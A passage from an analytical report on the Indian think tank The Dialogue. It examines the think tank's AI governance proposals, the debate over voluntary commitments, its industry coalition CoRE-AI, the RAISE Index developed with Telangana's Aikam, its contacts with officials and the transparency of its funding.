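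The Internet Freedom Foundation is also worried about the government itself. Shortly before the New Delhi summit, it and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, an American research centre, published *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026), which linked AI policy to the decline of democracy. The 2023 paper partly meets this concern by calling for explainable models in government, but its chapter on implementation presents the government as the organiser of the system and barely covers who would supervise the government's own use of AI.

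The Centre for Internet & Society, a research organisation, was milder in its comments on the January 2025 report. It welcomed the report as a step forward and hoped the public would have more chances to comment.

IT for Change's *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI* attacks the idea that AI is too difficult to govern, calling it a "myth of ungovernability", and blames India's light-touch approach for letting technology companies expand surveillance without safeguards. Shekar and colleagues could fairly reply that the pacing problem is about the speed of lawmaking, and that they too want regulation. Still, recent experience suggests that the Indian government can act quickly when it wants to. The labelling rules took effect about three months after IT for Change had commented on the draft. That speed left platforms very little time to prepare, as Freshfields noted.

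The sharpest disagreement is about voluntary commitments. Support for them comes partly from CeRAI, a centre for responsible AI headed by Balaraman Ravindran, who also led the committee behind the Guidelines. CeRAI's *Making AI Self-Regulation Work in India* reports a growing consensus that self-regulation should be central to AI governance. But the underlying paper acknowledges that civil society groups doubt that self-regulation works, and that it is unclear what counts as self-regulation or how to make it work in India. The companies' pledges at the February 2026 summit, which Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* calls the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, are voluntary.

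One critic, the Internet Freedom Foundation, said in its submission that principles such as fairness often remain aspirations unless backed by laws, enforcement and independent oversight. Sinha (2025), in *India’s New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, questioned whether the Guidelines count as a regulatory document, since they rely so heavily on industry self-regulation. Malhotra (2025), in *What It Will Take for India’s New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, credited them with including trust and inclusion but objected to their reliance on voluntary commitments, because self-regulation had failed in India before.

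The searches found no statement by The Dialogue specifically about voluntary commitments. Its 2023 plan for audits and accreditation comes closest to answering the critics, because it would provide independent oversight, which is one of their demands. An outside auditor is harder to satisfy than a company's own ethics committee, and customers can check a public certificate.

The critics have the better argument on enforcement, which the plan does not provide. A company that expects to fail an audit can choose not to apply, and the companies with the worst systems have the most reason to stay away. Customers could punish them for it, but the people at risk are often not the customers. A refused borrower, for instance, may have no other lender.

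Accreditation could still be useful within a binding system. The government could require it for credit and medical software, where a mistake can seriously harm someone who had no choice in the matter, and leave it optional for translation apps. This would fit the single regulation that Shekar and colleagues hoped for in the long term, although they did not propose compulsory accreditation.

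## Its work with companies and government, and its funding

In July 2024, The Dialogue launched the Coalition for Responsible Evolution of AI (CoRE-AI), which aims to write voluntary standards for AI in India. Its members include some of the largest companies those standards would cover, and The Dialogue runs its secretariat. The think tank has also worked with a public body in the southern state of Telangana to develop a tool for assessing AI systems. Searches found no public account of who pays for this work.

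### How CoRE-AI is set up

Dixit (2024), in *CoRE-AI*, reported that the coalition began with more than 30 members. BOOM's *India's CoRE-AI Coalition Unites Tech Giants And Academics To Promote Responsible AI* lists eight of them: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Indian IT company Infosys, Ashoka University, the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, and the start-ups CoRover.ai and Beatoven.ai. By the end of September 2024, the coalition had more than 35 members.

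Dixit names two members of its executive committee, both of whom represent business, though the committee may well have others. Suparna Singh is chief executive of the start-up Frammer AI, and Sangeeta Gupta is chief strategy officer of NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. At the launch, Singh asked for incentives for AI innovation, and Gupta asked for conditions that would help organisations adopt AI.

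The coalition has four working groups:

- AI and Innovation, which promotes AI made in India
- DPI and AI
- Human-centred AI, on well-being and social values
- AI Governance, which is meant to develop guidelines

Dixit says the second group, on DPI, deals with data protection and privacy. In Indian policy, however, DPI usually stands for digital public infrastructure, meaning shared public systems such as digital identity and payments, so the group may be about how AI fits into those systems.

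CoRE-AI's main aims are to build public trust through voluntary guidelines and to tell the government what companies, start-ups and academics think about regulation, according to The Hindu's *Google, Microsoft, Infosys, IIM B and Indian AI startups form new major*. The second aim makes it partly an advocacy group for its members. This is not improper, but The Dialogue therefore both studies AI regulation and helps companies put their case on it.

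None of the coalition members named in these reports represents consumers, patients or borrowers, whom The Dialogue's framework calls the impact population. Most members are unnamed, and some of them may represent these groups. If none does, a lender and its software supplier could both help write the coalition's guidelines, but a borrower they refused would have no say. Such guidelines would probably be weakest on complaints and compensation, which cost members money.

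Searches found no guideline or standard issued by CoRE-AI, although its own website may carry some. Its latest dated activity in the sources cited here is a new member's announcement from September 2024. Tech Policy Press' undated author profile, *Jameela Sahiba*, describes the coalition as operating. Rizvi and Shekar didn't mention it when they spoke for The Dialogue at a summit session in February 2026. They had no particular need to, so this doesn't show that the coalition has closed, but the sources don't confirm that it was still active in 2026. None of the reports on its launch mentions membership fees.

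### Contacts with officials

Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, sent a video message to the CoRE-AI launch. Krishnan said the government welcomed contributions from "a wide range of players" and was confident that the forum would help India lead on AI. The message supported the new coalition's participation in the debate but did not endorse any proposal. Two years later Krishnan said that new risks might require legislation, so the message had not committed the ministry to voluntary standards.

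The Dialogue had contact with officials before it published its main AI reports. On 12 January 2022, it launched a study with DeepStrat on the national security risks of weakening encryption. A press release carried by the news site ThePrint, *Former law enforcement officers and security experts highlight the National Security Challenges* (2022), names India's National Cybersecurity Coordinator, Rajesh Pant, in its account of the event.

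According to ITIF's listing, Rizvi took part in a discussion in the United States on 16 September 2025 about how to bring the Global South into an American AI alliance. The organisers, ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, wanted partnerships that would benefit both sides and contain China's technological influence. Containing that influence is an American foreign policy goal, and the listing does not show whether Rizvi agreed with it.

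The Dialogue had more direct contact with Indian lawmakers at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. On 16 February 2026 Sahiba joined a panel there on AI and the rule of law with two members of parliament, Sasmit Patra and Mathukumilli Sribharat, and Mahaveer Singhvi, a senior official at the foreign ministry. The consumer research group CUTS covered the panel in *THE TALK* (2026), which gives Sahiba's title as associate director for AI and public affairs. The speakers favoured light regulation with guardrails and recommended, among other things, a system for testing AI and certifying its quality. This system resembles the accreditation scheme that Shekar, Sahiba and colleagues proposed in 2023, but CUTS does not say who suggested it.

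*India's AI Future* (Ramachandran, 2026), the Jindal Global University white paper to which Sahiba contributed, also lists Abhishek Singh, an additional secretary at MeitY, as a contributor. The paper recommends *requiring* audits of high-impact systems for harm related to caste, gender, disability and language. That goes further than The Dialogue's 2023 plan, which relied on the market to encourage audits. As a university white paper, it does not bind the ministry.

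These contacts show that officials and politicians are willing to share a platform with The Dialogue. No source cited here reports that the think tank's staff have served on an official AI committee, where they could have helped draft a government text.

### The RAISE Index in Telangana

The clearest case of a public body using The Dialogue's work comes from a state, Telangana, rather than the central government. In January 2026 the state launched Aikam, an autonomous AI body anchored in the state government, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The event included the release of the Responsible AI Standard and Ethics (RAISE) Index, a tool for measuring how responsibly an organisation builds and uses AI. Neither Analytics India Magazine's *Telangana Launches Aikam, Global AI Innovation Entity, at Davos* nor Digital Watch's *Telangana launches Aikam to scale AI deployment* mentions The Dialogue.

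The Dialogue's part in the index became clear at a summit session on 20 February, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building the Next Wave of AI* (2026). The opening speaker, evidently Aikam's founding chief executive Phani Nagarjuna, said that Aikam and The Dialogue had developed the index together over about a year and a half. At the end of the session, Rizvi called it India's first tool for assessing readiness for responsible AI. The claim to be first is promotional, but the joint authorship is well supported, because Aikam had no obvious reason to share credit with a body that had not done the work. The dates suggest work began around August 2024, well before Aikam's formal launch.

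Companies can test their own systems against the index, during development or after release. Its requirements depend on how mature the company is. The index combines requirements from the European Union's AI Act, the American NIST framework, and guidance from Singapore and Britain, so a company selling in several countries can use a single assessment. Aikam said it would revise the index after pilots and consultation. It also pointed start-ups to the Telangana Data Exchange, where they can test their systems on government data in a closed environment before release.

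For a small company, one assessment is much cheaper than four. But the AI Act is binding law and the NIST framework is voluntary, so a good result on a combined index would not prove that a company had met its legal duties in Europe. Adjusting the requirements to a company's maturity also has a drawback, because a borrower wrongly refused a loan is harmed just as much if the lender is two years old as if it is an old bank. And a company that tests itself can stop testing once it gets a favourable result, which is why the 2023 plan for audits relied on an independent agency.

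Shekar moderated that session's panel of three company executives. Arundhati Bhattacharya of Salesforce called for a "global compact" against the misuse of AI and described a company office that reviews every product before release. Karna Chokshi, whose company makes voice agents, wanted developers to turn each regulator's rules into shared, open-source software checks that any company could add to its product. Chokshi also thought that companies should train models on customers' data only if the customers had opted in. The third executive, Ankush Sabharwal, runs CoRover.ai, one of CoRE-AI's first members.

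Chokshi's proposed default on customer data would restrict companies, so these sessions do more than let businesses ask for fewer rules. But nobody on the panel represented the people who talk to voice agents or are assessed by credit models.

### Influence on national policy

Telangana's adoption of the index shows that The Dialogue has some influence there, but the extent is unclear because no source cited here reports how many companies have used the index or whether a poor result has any consequence. There is less evidence of influence on the central government. Searches found no MeitY or NITI Aayog text that cites The Dialogue's AI work or adopts a proposal from it.

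CoRE-AI's preference for principles and voluntary guidelines matches the India AI Governance Guidelines, which appeared 16 months after the coalition's launch. But the government had favoured non-binding principles since at least 2021, so the coalition may have encouraged ministers to keep this approach but cannot have been its source.

Better evidence would be an official text that used a term or distinction particular to The Dialogue, such as "impact population" or the division between impacts and harms. Many organisations recommend transparency or fairness, so the presence of those words in a government document is very little evidence of where they came from. The consultation paper on AI regulation, still unpublished in early December 2026, will be the next chance to check.

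### The funding record

Searches found no donor list, annual report or set of accounts for The Dialogue. The organisation may still publish its funders on its own website or file accounts under a different registered name. But readers of its AI papers cannot easily tell from the sources cited here whether companies pay for its work, or how much.

If The Dialogue's legal form makes its yearly accounts public, they should show its total income and probably how much came from grants, but they might not name every donor.

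Foreign-funding records have a different gap, because they might omit grants from the Indian arms of American companies. An Indian non-profit must register with the home ministry, or get its permission, before it accepts donations from abroad, and the sources cited here do not show whether The Dialogue has done so. Even if it has not, it could still receive money from American technology companies. The law does not generally count ordinary payments for services as donations, and since a 2016 amendment it has not treated many foreign-owned Indian subsidiaries as foreign sources.

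The registration also gives the government power over think tanks. In February 2023 it suspended the foreign-funding licence of the Centre for Policy Research, one of India's best-known think tanks, and it later cancelled the centre's tax exemption. According to DW's *Is India stifling liberal think tanks?*, the centre could not pay salaries for six months and at least 80 staff left. Its lawyer told a court that it was being punished for "dissent". Nothing suggests that The Dialogue has faced similar pressure, but the case shows that a think tank's independence from the government matters as much as its independence from companies, especially for one that depends on access to officials.

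On Think Tanks' *Funding challenges and future prospects for Indian think tanks* reports survey results showing that most Indian think tanks are funded mainly from within the country, and that a majority agreed they were short of new sources of funding. An organisation in that position would find it hard to turn down a large company's grant, though the survey cannot show whether The Dialogue has had to make that choice.

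CoRE-AI, The Dialogue's coalition, needs secretariat staff to organise meetings, write drafts and recruit members. Members' fees, a grant or The Dialogue's general budget could pay for this work. Membership alone is not evidence of a donation, so it would be wrong to describe Google or Microsoft as funders of The Dialogue because they joined the coalition.

### The connection with SAS

The Dialogue's best-documented relationship with a business is with SAS, an American data and AI company. Reggie Townsend, who leads SAS's data ethics practice, was one of four outside experts who reviewed the 2023 paper by Shekar and colleagues. The others were a former researcher at Italy's data protection authority, a retired Indian civil servant who had worked on competition and telecoms policy, and a Brazilian lawyer. The paper's opening pages list no sponsor, and the authors take responsibility for any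 errors.

SAS (2024) announced on 30 September 2024 that it had joined CoRE-AI and planned to use the working groups to develop models of AI governance for India. Sahiba, a co-author of the 2023 paper, welcomed the company on behalf of the secretariat, and Townsend called the arrangement a "partnership". The announcement doesn't mention money.

So SAS had a chance to comment on The Dialogue's main framework before joining its coalition. SAS sells analytical software to banks and other organisations, and it had a commercial interest in a framework that makes buyers share responsibility for harm instead of putting it all on developers. If Townsend pushed the paper in that direction, the effect was modest, because the paper still attributes most causes of harm to developers. Outside review by people who build AI is normal and often useful. There is no evidence that SAS paid for the paper or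 that Townsend asked for any particular change.

### The wider concern about company money

The Dialogue's funding is worth examining because technology companies pay for policy work in India. *Big Tech Lobbying in India*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, examines the campaign against the Digital Competition Bill, a 2024 proposal to prevent the largest platforms from abusing their market power. SOMO does not name The Dialogue, and its subject is competition law, not AI.

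SOMO describes how companies funded think tanks, consultancies and events that repeated their arguments, and could then cite the results as support. A researcher described this to SOMO as "a loop". In April 2024, the technology policy outlet MediaNama held an event on the bill funded by companies including Meta and Google, which also took part. A scholar at the International Center for Law & Economics warned that the bill could stifle innovation, without disclosing that the centre received money from Amazon and Meta. The government withdrew the bill in August 2025, which SOMO attributes to the lobbying.

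Part of this account relies on one unnamed researcher involved in the dispute, and people outside the companies could also sincerely doubt the bill. The example of the undisclosed funding is still persuasive, because readers who knew about it would have judged the scholar's warning differently. Readers would also judge a think tank's argument for voluntary AI standards differently if they knew that the companies concerned were paying it.

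Google and Amazon opposed that bill, and Google and Amazon Web Services are members of CoRE-AI. These facts make it fair to put the question to The Dialogue, but they do not answer it. Agreeing with companies is poor evidence of being paid by them, since a researcher can favour flexible rules for honest reasons. The 2023 paper also recommended measures that companies might resist, such as published audit reports and, eventually, a single AI regulation for the whole country.

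Searches found no statement by The Dialogue about its independence from funders or members. The SAS announcement includes a short description of the think tank, which gives June 2017 as its founding date and credits it with "a credible and constructive voice". The University of Leeds used the same words when it announced Basu's appointment. Organisations usually supply such descriptions themselves, so the phrase is probably The Dialogue's own and not the judgement of either institution. A list of its donors, with amounts, and a funding note in each report would support the claim far better.
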